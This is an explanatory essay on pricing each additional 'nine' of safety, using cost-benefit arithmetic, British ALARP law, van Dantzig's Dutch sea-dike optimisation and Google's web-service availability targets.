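# The cost and benefit of additional nines of safety

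## What a nine of safety is and how to price the next one

A nine is a unit of reliability. Engineers count the nines at the front of a success rate, so a machine that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.999% of the time has five. Companies that run servers quote their availability this way, and the same count works for safety if "success" means that nobody gets hurt. Each further nine cuts the probability of failure tenfold, but it also brings expense, delay or lost function. For almost any system, these drawbacks eventually outweigh the harm that another nine would prevent. Where that happens depends on how bad a failure would be and how fast the drawbacks grow with each nine.

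### Counting in nines

If p is the probability of failure, the number of nines is n = −log₁₀(p), or equivalently p = 10⁻ⁿ. The last column below shows how much each nine subtracts from the probability of failure, starting from a system that always fails.

| Success rate | Failure probability | Nines | Mean uses between failures | Failures in a million uses | Failures this nine prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
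| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 99.999% | 0.00001 | 5 | 100,000 | 10 | 90 |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 9 |

The number of nines can be fractional. A success rate of 99.5% is 2.3 nines, and halving the failure probability always adds 0.3 of a nine. The mathematician Terence Tao (2021), in *Nines of safety*, proposed nines as a general unit for the chance of avoiding death, accident or illness. He rounds to one decimal place because such probabilities are seldom known more precisely. He argues that percentages obscure important differences near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.3 of a nine, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.01.

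Nines are closely related to two other units, log odds and the micromort. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares safety standards across fields in log odds, log₁₀((1 − p)/p), which is almost equal to n when p is below one in a hundred. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so an activity that carries one micromort has six nines. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, trace the micromort to a suggestion by Ronald Howard in the 1970s.

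A count of nines is meaningful only with a stated unit of exposure, such as per day or per person per year. If an activity has probability p of failure and is repeated m times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is close to m·p while that product is small. The count therefore falls by about log₁₀(m), so ten times the exposure removes one nine. The arithmetic is the same whether the extra exposure comes from more time or more people. By Tao's conversion table, going from a day to a year removes 2.6 nines, and going from a year to a decade removes 1.0. A machine with three nines per day therefore has only about half a nine per year, or a 31% chance of failing within the year. A risk with six nines per person per year has a 63% chance of striking at least one person in a city of a million each year.

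Both of those sums assume that the failures are independent. Tao's counterexample is a workforce in which trained people always do a task correctly and untrained people always fail. If 1% are untrained, a worker picked at random has a 99% chance (two nines) of doing one task correctly and the same chance of doing a thousand tasks correctly, because the same 1% fail throughout. This kind of correlation bunches failures together without changing the average failure rate, which is 1% of tasks either way. The expected loss is also unchanged if losses simply add up, but it is higher if a thousand failures at once are worse than a thousand spread over a century.

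### Why each nine is worth a tenth of the last

The fourth and sixth columns of the table lead to opposite conclusions about the value of later nines, and much confusion about reliability comes from reading only one of them. Each nine multiplies the average number of uses between failures by ten. By that measure, the sixth nine is as large an improvement as the first in relative terms and much larger in absolute terms, since it adds 900,000 uses to the average wait. But the sixth nine prevents only nine failures per million uses, while the first prevents 900,000.

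The marginal payoff of a nine is the expected loss it removes, where expected loss is the probability of failure times the loss if failure occurs, summed over the exposure. Tao ends his proposal by saying that the right question about a precaution is "How many extra nines of safety does it add?" That question is useful for combining probabilities, because the failure rates of independent precautions multiply, so their nines add and the mental arithmetic is easier. But it is a misleading guide to what a precaution is worth, because a nine added at a failure probability of 0.1 prevents a hundred thousand times as much harm as a nine added at 0.000001.

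The time between failures measures value only when the first failure ends the activity for good. If a plant yields a fixed benefit every year until it fails permanently, and the future is not discounted, its total worth is proportional to the expected time to failure, so each added nine multiplies it by ten. With a discount rate r and an annual failure probability p, the plant is worth roughly 1/(r + p) years of benefit. At r = 3.5%, one nine per year gives 7.4 years' worth, two nines give 22.2, three give 27.8 and four give 28.5, against a ceiling of 28.6. Returns therefore diminish once the failure probability drops below the discount rate. Someone who thinks the far future deserves no discount will not accept this, and for irreversible failures that disagreement can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

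### The optimum under two cost curves

The standard method for ordinary, survivable failures is to choose the failure probability that minimizes the sum of the investment in safety and the present value of the remaining risk. *Economic Optimization*, a chapter of TU Delft's online engineering textbook, describes this method, which the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out in 1956 to choose the height of Dutch sea dikes. If the structure lasts indefinitely and p is the yearly probability of failure, the present value of the remaining risk is p·D/r, where D is the damage from one failure and r is the discount rate. Below, L stands for the whole loss that would follow if failure were certain, including any adjustment such as the division by r.

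Take the simplest price first. Each nine costs the same amount c. The total cost of having n nines is then

T(n) = c·n + L·10⁻ⁿ

The first term rises steadily and the second collapses. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = L·ln(10)·10⁻ⁿ, where the left side is the marginal cost of a nine and the right side its marginal payoff. Solving for n,

n* = log₁₀(L·ln(10)/c)

With L = $1 billion and c = $1 million, L/c is 1,000. Multiplying by ln(10) ≈ 2.303 gives 2,303, and the base-10 logarithm of that is the optimal number of nines, about 3.36. If L is $10 billion instead, the optimum is about 4.36. Any tenfold increase in L adds exactly one nine to the optimum.

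The same equation implies that the expected loss remaining at the optimum, L·10⁻ⁿ, always equals c/ln(10), or about $430,000 here, regardless of L. If ten times as much is at stake, it is worth spending $1 million more to bring the expected loss down to the same level. If each nine really costs the same, high stakes do little to justify high residual risk.

Now let the first nine cost c and each later one ten times the last. The bill for n nines is (c/9)·(10ⁿ − 1), and the same procedure gives

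n* = ½·log₁₀(9L/c)

The half in front is the important part. With the same $1 billion and a first nine at $1 million, the optimum is 2.0 nines. At $10 billion it is 2.5. Tenfold stakes now buy only half a nine, and the remaining expected loss grows by a factor of about 3.2, from $10.5 million to $33 million. In whole nines, and in millions of dollars, the two curves compare like this:

| Nines | Expected loss | Spent, flat price | Total, flat price | Spent, tenfold price | Total, tenfold price |
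|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 11 | **21** |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | **4** | 111 | 112 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 | 1,111 | 1,111 |

On the tenfold curve, the fourth nine alone costs as much as the disaster. On the flat curve, someone who can only buy whole nines should stop at three, but buying a fourth wastes only $100,000.

At a flat price, overshooting the optimum by one nine costs 0.6c more than necessary and undershooting it by one nine costs 2.9c more, so a planner who is unsure should err on the side of too much safety. On the tenfold curve, the two mistakes cost about the same, so there is no longer a reason to err in that direction.

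Real costs need not follow either curve. If each nine costs k times the last, a tenfold increase in stakes justifies 1/(1 + log₁₀k) of an additional nine, which is 0.77 when the cost doubles each time and a third when it rises a hundredfold. The number of nines worth buying therefore depends heavily on k, and estimates of k vary widely by field. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving programme, has said that each nine took about the same amount of work, while Google's engineers say the cost rises steeply for web services.

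TU Delft insists on a final check that the reduction in expected loss exceeds the full investment. The derivative gives the best number of nines, n*, among the safer designs, but even the best of these can be worse than doing nothing. A large fixed outlay, such as the cost of setting up a safety programme, doesn't appear in the derivative and so doesn't change n*, but it can exceed everything the programme saves.

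### Building a nine and proving it

The price so far covers only making a system safer. Showing that it is safer is a separate cost, which scales differently with each added nine.

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% gives N ≈ ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. So after N trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. Demonstrating three nines at this confidence takes 3,000 trials without a failure, four nines takes 30,000, and nine nines takes 3 billion. If one trial fails, demonstrating three nines takes about 4,700 trials.

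Each additional nine thus requires ten times as much evidence, even where the engineering cost does not grow tenfold. In the flat-price example, with $1 billion at stake and $1 million per nine, the optimum was 3.4 nines. If a buyer or regulator gives credit only for nines that a clean record has demonstrated, and each trial costs $100, the optimum drops to 3.1. At $1,000 a trial, it drops to 2.7. With testing included, the price per nine is no longer flat and is much closer to the tenfold curve.

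A system that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail the test. A system with exactly three nines has a one in twenty chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure probability has to be about 1 in 28,000, or 4.5 nines, which is one and a half nines more than the test is meant to prove. The builders also have to suspect that the system is that safe before the trials start.

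*Five Nine Problems*, an essay on a software engineering blog, says that proof is often the hardest part of building a system to five nines. It argues that testing alone is usually not enough, because a directed test gives great confidence in the code path it exercises but no information about bugs elsewhere. This problem is separate from the rule of three, which assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, so its guarantee doesn't cover inputs that never come up in testing. The essay also calls five nines a big waste where one nine would do.

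Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show a high level of safety. Two independent safeguards with three nines each provide six nines together. Showing three nines takes 3,000 clean trials for each safeguard, while showing six nines by testing the pair as a unit takes 3 million. This saving depends entirely on the safeguards being independent, and testing each one separately gives no evidence about common-cause failures, in which one event disables both. Independence is a claim about the design that may well be true, but an engineer who uses this shortcut needs a separate argument for it.

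### Putting deaths into the sum

L is easy to write down when a failure only breaks equipment. When a failure kills people, public bodies use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to preventing one expected death through small reductions in risk spread over many people. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The current figure works out to $14.20 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death.

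Spiegelhalter and Pearson, for example, put the risk of death from a general anaesthetic itself at 1 in 100,000, or 10 micromorts, which is five nines of safety. A sixth nine would remove 9 of those micromorts and is worth about $128 per operation at the American rate. The seventh is worth $12.80 and the eighth $1.28. A monitoring device that cut the risk tenfold for $50 an operation would therefore be well worth buying, but a second device with the same price and the same tenfold effect would cost about four times what it was worth.

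Britain uses a much lower figure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety there, estimates in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* that one fatal injury at work costs society £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. The human cost is £1,694,000, and the rest is lost output, healthcare, insurance and administration. At $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $2.9 million, a fifth of the American value. If deaths make up the whole loss, using the British figure lowers the optimum by 0.7 of a nine at a flat price and by 0.35 on the tenfold curve. The discount rate also matters. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis apply 3.5% a year to costs but an effective 1.5% to health and safety benefits, because people value safety more as they grow richer. Over an indefinite horizon, benefits discounted at 1.5% are worth 2.3 times as much as at 3.5%, which raises the flat-price optimum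 by almost 0.4 of a nine.

British law deliberately favours safety when weighing costs against benefits. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal read this to mean that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable") explains that the law can therefore require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits. In its extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is clearly grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 clearly isn't.

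In between, there is no fixed formula. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account, and offers rules of thumb that date from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs may be up to three times the benefits when workers bear the risk. For the public, the multiple is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example using 2003 values. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Preventing the deaths is worth 20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684, and including the injuries brings the total benefit of eliminating the risk to £9,283. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company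 might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

Those sums are small for a catastrophe because the plant already has five nines per year. Without the factor of 10, a sixth nine would be worth nine-tenths of the £9,283, or about £8,400, and a seventh about £840. With the factor, the seventh is worth about £8,400. In general, at a flat price per nine, a disproportion factor raises the optimal number of nines by its base-10 logarithm, because it multiplies L. A factor of two adds 0.3 of a nine, three adds 0.5, and ten adds one full nine. On the tenfold curve, each adds half as much. By this calculation, the disproportion rule adds about one nine at most, even though it sounds close to a ban on economizing.

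Under HSE's checklist, however, a company cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from established good practice unless its alternative is demonstrably at least as effective, nor can it use the analysis to justify an intolerable risk. The calculation matters mostly for new or complicated hazards, where the inputs are also least reliable. According to the checklist, some inputs may have ranges of a factor of three or more. This uncertainty is a decent argument for erring toward safety when each nine costs the same, because falling one nine short is then about five times as costly as overshooting by one. The argument is weak when each nine costs ten times as much as the last.

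Critics of nuclear regulation think that regulators have pushed safety well past the optimum. In its March 2026 response to a review by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, the UK government complained of a "culture of risk aversion" and pointed to a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the radiation dose the public receives from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain gets 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government says the target leads regulators to impose upgrades that have no health benefit. The Taskforce had proposed changing the legal test itself, replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, the law firm Burges Salmon's note on the review, traces that proposal to a judge's remark in *Quantum v Baker* that the gross disproportion test is "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording".

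The UK government has made a narrower promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. Progress on the wider programme has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

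## Sea dikes in the Netherlands

On 1 February 1953, a storm surge broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places. It killed more than 1,800 people, flooded 150,000 hectares, and caused damage equal to about a tenth of the country's yearly output. Within three weeks the government set up the Delta Commission, led by hydraulic engineers, to work out how to prevent another such disaster. The Commission asked David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. His answer is an unusually simple example of pricing a nine, because each nine of protection against high water cost about the same.

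### What a nine costs in height

Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. The trouble is that a higher one can always come. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder looked at fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, and found that the chance of the sea exceeding a given level fell exponentially with height. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, gives the line as

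h = 2.03 − 0.75·log₁₀(p)

where p is the probability that the sea rises above h metres at least once in a year. Each further nine therefore takes 0.75 m of dike. A dike with two nines per year is 3.53 m high and one with four nines is 5.03 m.

According to *1953 great flood*, the water at Hook of Holland reached 3.85 m above NAP (the Dutch reference level, close to average sea level) in 1953. On van Dantzig's line, the sea reaches that level about once in 270 years, so someone who lives to 80 has a one in four chance of seeing it.

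The line is much less certain further up. Showing five nines per year from the record alone would take about 300,000 years without a flood, and van Dantzig had no reliable data from before 1888. He admitted that nobody had grounds to assume the extrapolation would hold in the long run. The highest floods on record also tended to be higher than Wemelsfelder's original line predicted, perhaps because a different type of storm caused them, so van Dantzig's colleagues fitted a new line only to storms that had followed similar paths.

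### The optimal height

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* writes the same relation in base e, as p = e^(−(h−A)/B), where A = 1.96 m and B = 0.33 m. Each additional nine therefore requires another B·ln(10) = 0.76 m of height.

The model assumes that a flood does no damage if the water stays below the top of the dike, but that if the water goes over, everything in the polder (the low land inside the dikes) is lost, at a cost of D. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Optimal Static Decisions*, notes that van Dantzig had no computer and chose assumptions that let him solve the mathematics by hand.

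As in the general method, the aim is to minimize the sum of the building cost and the present value of all future flood losses:

T(h) = I₀ + I·(h − h₀) + p·D/r′

Here I₀ is the fixed cost of starting work, I is the cost per metre, h₀ is the present height and r′ is the "reduced" interest rate, the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. Van Dantzig subtracted growth because a flood causes greater losses as the country gets richer.

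Raising the dike by a small amount x costs I·x. It also cuts the flood probability by p·x/B, which is worth p·D·x/(B·r′). The dike is at its best height when these two amounts are equal, so

p = I·B·r′/D

For South Holland, the Commission used D = 24.2 billion guilders, r′ = 0.015, I = 40.1 million guilders per metre and B = 0.33 m. The numerator is 40.1 million × 0.33 × 0.015, or about 198,500 guilders. Dividing by 24.2 billion gives a flood probability of about 8 in a million per year, which TU Delft rounds to 1 in 125,000. The dike height for that probability is 1.96 − 0.33·ln(0.0000082) = 5.83 m, about two metres above the 1953 water level.

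We can check this by adding one nine at a time. Each nine requires raising the dike by 0.76 m. At 40.1 million guilders per metre, that costs about 30 million guilders. The amounts below are in millions of guilders.

| Yearly flood probability | Dike height | Expected loss remaining | Saved by this nine | Cost of this nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.48 m | 16,133 | | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.24 m | 1,613 | 14,520 | 30 |
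| 1 in 10,000 | 5.00 m | 161 | 1,452 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.76 m | 16 | 145 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.52 m | 1.6 | 14.5 | 30 |

Reducing the chance of a flood from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 saves almost five times what it costs. The next nine, which reduces the chance to 1 in 1 million, costs the same but saves only half of what it costs.

The project also has to be worth its fixed cost, and it easily is. With these values, the existing dikes were 3.25 m high and had a 1 in 50 chance of flooding each year, which makes the expected loss about 32 billion guilders. Raising them to 5.83 m costs 213 million guilders, including a fixed cost of 110 million.

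Each additional nine costs about the same because the building cost rises linearly with height while the risk falls exponentially. Van Dantzig knew the linear cost was an approximation, since a taller dike needs a broader base, but he found it very close for Central Holland over the relevant heights. The cost can rise faster on bad ground. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) gives figures for the Alblasserwaard, an area near Rotterdam with weak, peaty soil. They imply that a project adding one nine there costs about 1.5 times as much as the previous such project, still far less than ten times as much. At that rate, having ten times as much at stake justifies about 0.85 of an additional nine.

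### Uncertain constants and human lives

Van Dantzig called many of his inputs "doubtful constants". The interest rate bothered him in particular, because he found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on a fluctuating rate at a haphazardly chosen moment. He estimated r′ at between 1% and 3%. The optimal probability is proportional to r′, so it varies by a factor of three across that range, which is about half a nine, or 36 cm of dike height.

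His solution was to use the worst values he considered realistic, which were the highest for the damage, the flood probability and the sinking of the land, and the lowest for the building cost and the interest rate. This gave a height of 6.73 m. He thought that using the worst value for everything was rather pessimistic, and that about 6.00 m was a reasonable estimate of a sufficiently safe height.

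The 73 cm between those two figures adds about one nine of safety. Using the Commission's values, building one nine too many wastes about 19 million guilders, while building one too few costs about 89 million in net extra losses, so it made sense to lean towards the higher figure.

Human lives were harder to value. Van Dantzig considered using what the state paid to prevent deaths elsewhere, for example at unguarded railway crossings, but those amounts varied too much to provide a norm. He then tried doubling the material damage to account for the deaths. He wrote that for the 1953 flood this would come to about 100,000 guilders per death, which he thought far too high for a general norm. His own figures (1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage and 1,800 deaths) give about a million guilders per death.

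The slip makes little difference to the height of the dike. At 100,000 guilders per death, counting deaths would add about a tenth to the 1953 damage, which justifies 3 cm of extra height. At a million guilders, it would double the damage, which justifies 23 cm. Van Dantzig saw that any value he considered acceptable would barely raise the dikes, and he thought it made no sense to add a centimetre for human lives. He proposed multiplying the damage by a factor that covered deaths as well as the disorganization and shock of a flood, and he used a factor of two in his own calculation. He thought the responsible authorities had to choose the factor because it could not be derived from mathematics or economics. The factor works like the disproportion factor in British safety law.

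Later Dutch studies did assign a monetary value to lives. Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* used about €7 million per statistical life, plus amounts for injury and evacuation. These and other intangible losses made up about 30% of the total damage. Leaving them out would have lowered the optimal safety level by only 0.15 of a nine.

### Why the law stopped at 1 in 10,000

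The 1958 Delta Act set the standard for Central Holland, which includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, at 1 in 10,000 per year, with a design water level of 5.00 m at Hook of Holland. This was less strict than van Dantzig's optimum of 1 in 125,000. TU Delft attributes the 1 in 10,000 figure to later political discussions. Eijgenraam says more specifically that the Commission guessed floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water levels above the design level, since some water could wash over a dike without breaking it. If so, a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the design level would mean a 1 in 125,000 chance of a flood, which matches van Dantzig's optimum and adds a fifth nine without the cost of higher dikes.

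According to Eijgenraam, Van Dantzig wrote in his final report of 1960 that he was greatly disappointed and considered the legal level clearly too low. If water above the design level always causes a flood, stopping at four nines saved about 33 million guilders in building costs but added 148 million in expected losses.

Even so, the Dutch standards were extremely strict by international comparison. The usual American standard is 1 in 100 per year.

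### Growing wealth and sinking land

Van Dantzig estimated that the dikes would sink by about 0.7 m per century relative to the sea, reducing their safety by almost one nine. He assumed that later generations would periodically raise them again to restore the original flood probability.

Van Dantzig's rule restores the same flood probability after each heightening. Eijgenraam showed that this is the wrong target when the country gets richer, because the damage from a flood keeps growing. The target should be a constant expected yearly loss (probability times damage), so the probability has to fall as wealth grows. At 2% growth a year, the damage rises tenfold in about 115 years. Central Holland would need an additional nine over that time just to keep its expected loss constant, on top of what it needs to make up for the sinking land.

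Van Dantzig had also asked only how much to build, not when. The best timing depends on fixed costs, which are about €325 million per project in the Alblasserwaard, so frequent small improvements there are wasteful. Eijgenraam calculated that the best plan there is to add about 52 cm every 54 years. Under that plan, the ideal flood probability (in 2015 terms) drops from about 1 in 950 just before a project to 1 in 17,000 just after it, then gradually rises again. The optimal level of safety therefore varies by more than one nine over each cycle.

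Van Dantzig's error was harmless for the first round of building. When Eijgenraam reran the Central Holland calculation with van Dantzig's pessimistic inputs, the first heightening fell only from 244 cm to 236 cm. The later ones grew from 75 cm to 129 cm, while the interval between them stayed roughly the same.

Over the following fifty years, the economy grew by about 3.8% a year, while van Dantzig's pessimistic scenario had assumed 2%. With interest at 4%, using the actual growth rate would have reduced r′, the interest rate minus the growth rate, to 0.002, and the formula would have recommended a much higher dike. If growth matches the interest rate, r′ is zero and the formula has no finite answer. Luckily, the sea rose much more slowly than van Dantzig had feared, so the expected loss still grew at close to his pessimistic rate.

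### A nine for everyone or for three regions

In 2008, a second Delta Committee recommended tightening all the flood standards at least tenfold, mainly because the population and the economy had grown so much since 1953. The economy was five times as large. If each additional nine costs the same, that growth alone justifies adding 0.7 of a nine where the old standard had been right.

But most of the old standards had never been optimal. As Kind explains, the first Delta Commission analysed costs and benefits only for Central Holland. It set the other coastal standards by comparing potential damage and ignored what protection would cost in each place. The standard of 1 in 1,250 for the upper Rhine and Meuse came from a separate committee in 1993, which considered only 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250 because it was worried about the environmental damage from dike works.

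Kind calculated what a nine costs for each dike ring, which is an area enclosed by a continuous line of dikes, dunes or high ground. Three examples show how much the answer varies:

| Dike ring | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of one nine | Damage divided by cost | Optimal yearly flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-3, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| 43, Betuwe | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
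| 50, Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood would do less than a tenth as much damage in Zutphen as in the Betuwe, but Zutphen's optimal standard is about half a nine higher because its dikes are much cheaper to improve. Across 73 cases, Kind found that the optimal standard was 1 in N, where N is roughly 38 times the ratio of damage to cost. With Kind's discount rate of 5.5% in place of r′, Van Dantzig's formula gives a similar multiplier of ln(10)/0.055, or about 42.

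*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, by the project's research group, compares the group's plan with the Committee's proposal to tighten all standards tenfold, which would have cost €11.5 billion. The group recommended stricter standards in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse area, southern Flevoland around the fast-growing city of Almere, and some dike rings near Rotterdam. That would cost €3.7 billion and still capture two-thirds of the benefits. Each investment in these regions would return at least 5.5% in its first year, compared with an average of 1% in the others.

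The best places for another nine were mostly along the rivers. The old standards were strictest on the coast, where the land is lowest relative to the sea, but damage depends more on how deep the water gets after a breach. In many river areas, the water would be four or five metres deep.

The 80% confidence interval for an optimal standard spans a factor of five on average, so a calculated standard of 1 in 2,000 could range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of the dike rings was more robust than the individual standards, and the decision between the two plans depended on that ranking. The government accepted the group's conclusions in 2012, and the chairman of the second Delta Committee agreed with them later that year.

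### The 2017 standards

The legal standards that took effect in 2017 set the acceptable yearly probability that a stretch of dike fails, whereas the old ones set the probability that the water exceeds the level the dike was designed for. In setting the new standards, the government considered the economic optimum, each resident's risk of dying in a flood, and the risk of many deaths at once. Either of these last two criteria can require more nines than the economic optimum does.

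The law fixes the standards, but the optimum shifts over time. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) proposes a way to update the standards without rerunning the full computer model. It extends van Dantzig's formula to include growth, rising water and repeated heightening, and tests the extended formula on 73 dike segments. The resulting return periods differed from Kind's by only about 5% on average, or about 10% at a lower discount rate.

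They also point out that a standard for failure probability doesn't account for measures that make failures less harmful. A dike with a clay core breaches more slowly than one with a sand core, so less water gets through. At Grebbe on the Rhine, they estimate flood damage at €25 billion for a sand-core dike and €11 billion for the same type with a sheet-pile wall inside. By their formula, the second dike needs about 0.3 fewer nines. But under a fixed standard, a manager looking for the cheapest compliant design has no reason to pay for the wall.

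### Failures that the design figure left out

The Netherlands moved to failure probabilities partly because a premise of the old law did not always hold. Van Dantzig's model includes only one kind of failure, in which the water rises above the dike. The old law relied on the premise that, in a well-built dike, every other kind of failure would be about ten times less likely.

A national project known in English as Floris tested this by estimating the probability of each kind of failure. TU Delft reports that river dikes designed for a 1 in 1,250 water level often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100 per year. Floods at these dikes therefore appeared to be about 12.5 times more common than the design figure, whereas the Delta Commission had guessed they would be 12.5 times rarer. For the country as a whole, Kind reports that flood probabilities were on average two to five times higher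 than the legal standards suggested.

The main cause was piping, in which water seeping under a dike washes out sand and forms channels until the dike collapses. This can happen well before the water reaches the top of the dike. Eijgenraam mentions New Orleans as a similar case, where flood defences failed under water pressure long before the water could have flowed over them.

Kolen and Nicolai argue that the current Dutch method overestimates the probability of flooding because it treats stretches of dike as independent, leaves out emergency measures and does not follow the failure process to its end. The assumption of independence matters a lot when checking the estimates against history. The country had no major flood in the sixty years after 1953. If twenty river areas each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of flooding every year, the chance of sixty years without a flood would be about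 1 in 170,000. But the areas share the same rivers, so their bad years tend to coincide. If they always flooded in the same years, the chance would be 55%. The lack of floods is therefore weak evidence against a 1 in 100 risk in a single area, but much stronger evidence against twenty independent risks of that size.

If the estimates are even roughly right, extra height was poor value for money on the worst river dikes. Suppose a dike has a 0.0008 yearly chance of overflowing and a 0.0092 chance of failing in some other way, for a total of 1 in 100. Raising it enough to add one nine of protection against overflowing cuts the first chance to 0.00008. The total falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0093, a gain of 0.03 of a nine. The example somewhat understates the benefit of actual projects, because rebuilding a dike usually also makes it wider and stronger. The cost estimates behind the 2017 standards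 assume a shape that can withstand soil failures.

Leaving out these failures seems to have distorted the target less than it distorted the estimate of how close the dikes were to meeting it. Den Heijer and colleagues still model only water coming over the top of the dikes, but they report that including a second type of failure at seven locations left the optimal probability more or less unchanged.

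Some safety improvements cost very little. *Flood Risks and Safety in the Netherlands (Floris)* found that several dike rings had a high flood probability because people might fail to close the gates in the flood defences. In almost all of these cases, nobody had properly defined the closing procedure. Several regional water boards have since written down the procedures and started regular drills.

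## Availability targets for Google's web services

Each nine of flood protection cost Central Holland about the same amount. Google's engineers describe costs that rise much more steeply with each nine for web services, and they believe that too much reliability can be bad even for a service's users. They usually measure availability, the share of time a service works or, more often at Google, the share of requests that succeed. Google counts requests because its large services run in many places at once and are almost never completely down.

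### A minimum and a maximum

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's handbook on reliability engineering, treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A team with a target of 99.99% wants to beat it, but only slightly. If the team beats it by a large margin, its engineers could have spent some of their effort on adding features, cleaning up old code or cutting running costs.

The target depends on the service. Google might promise business customers of Gmail and Docs 99.9% availability each quarter, with contractual penalties for missing it. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its business products, because YouTube was still changing fast and new features mattered more than availability. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that most Google services aim for 99.99% and some global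 cloud services for 99.999%.

To decide whether another nine is worthwhile, Google asks how much revenue it would add. Its example is a service with $1 million in revenue and 99.9% availability. Raising availability to 99.99% would serve another 0.09% of requests, worth $1 million × 0.0009 = $900, so the improvement is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, $900 pays for about six hours of work.

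For a service that earns $100 billion a year, the same nine is worth $90 million a year, or 300 engineers.

| Improvement | Requests rescued per million | Worth at $1 million revenue | Worth at $100 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | 9,000 | $9,000 | $900 million |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 900 | $900 | $90 million |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | 90 | $90 | $9 million |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 9 | $9 | $900,000 |

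Some work is worth paying for on a large service but not on a small one, because a software fix costs about the same to write no matter how many requests it keeps from failing. Spare machines, by contrast, cost more as traffic grows.

The calculation assumes that every request has equal value. Google admits that this is often untrue, since a new user's failed sign-up matters more than a failed automatic check for new email. The calculation also assumes that a failed request earns nothing, although many people try again. If nine out of ten failed requests succeed on a second attempt, the $900 falls to $90. On the other hand, counting only the provider's revenue leaves out most of its customers' losses. When Gmail goes down, every business that relies on it loses working time, and Google bears only part of that loss through penalties and damage to its reputation.

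### Does each nine cost 100 times the last?

Google's chapter says that an improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". It supports this only with the phrase "experience shows", gives no cost data, and doesn't say whether an increment means a whole nine. In the blog post *10x/9 Rule*, Ewerlof, a software engineer, gives a different rule of thumb, that each additional nine makes the system ten times as expensive. He also relies on experience, and concedes that the mathematics of cost is less straightforward than that of downtime.

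The two rules give very different costs for the next nine. Suppose the $100 billion service pays $1 million a year to go from 99.9% to 99.99%. Going to 99.999% would earn it another $9 million a year. If that step costs 100 times as much as the previous one, the company would pay $100 million and lose $91 million. At ten times as much, it would pay $10 million and lose $1 million. At the same cost, it would pay $1 million and gain $8 million.

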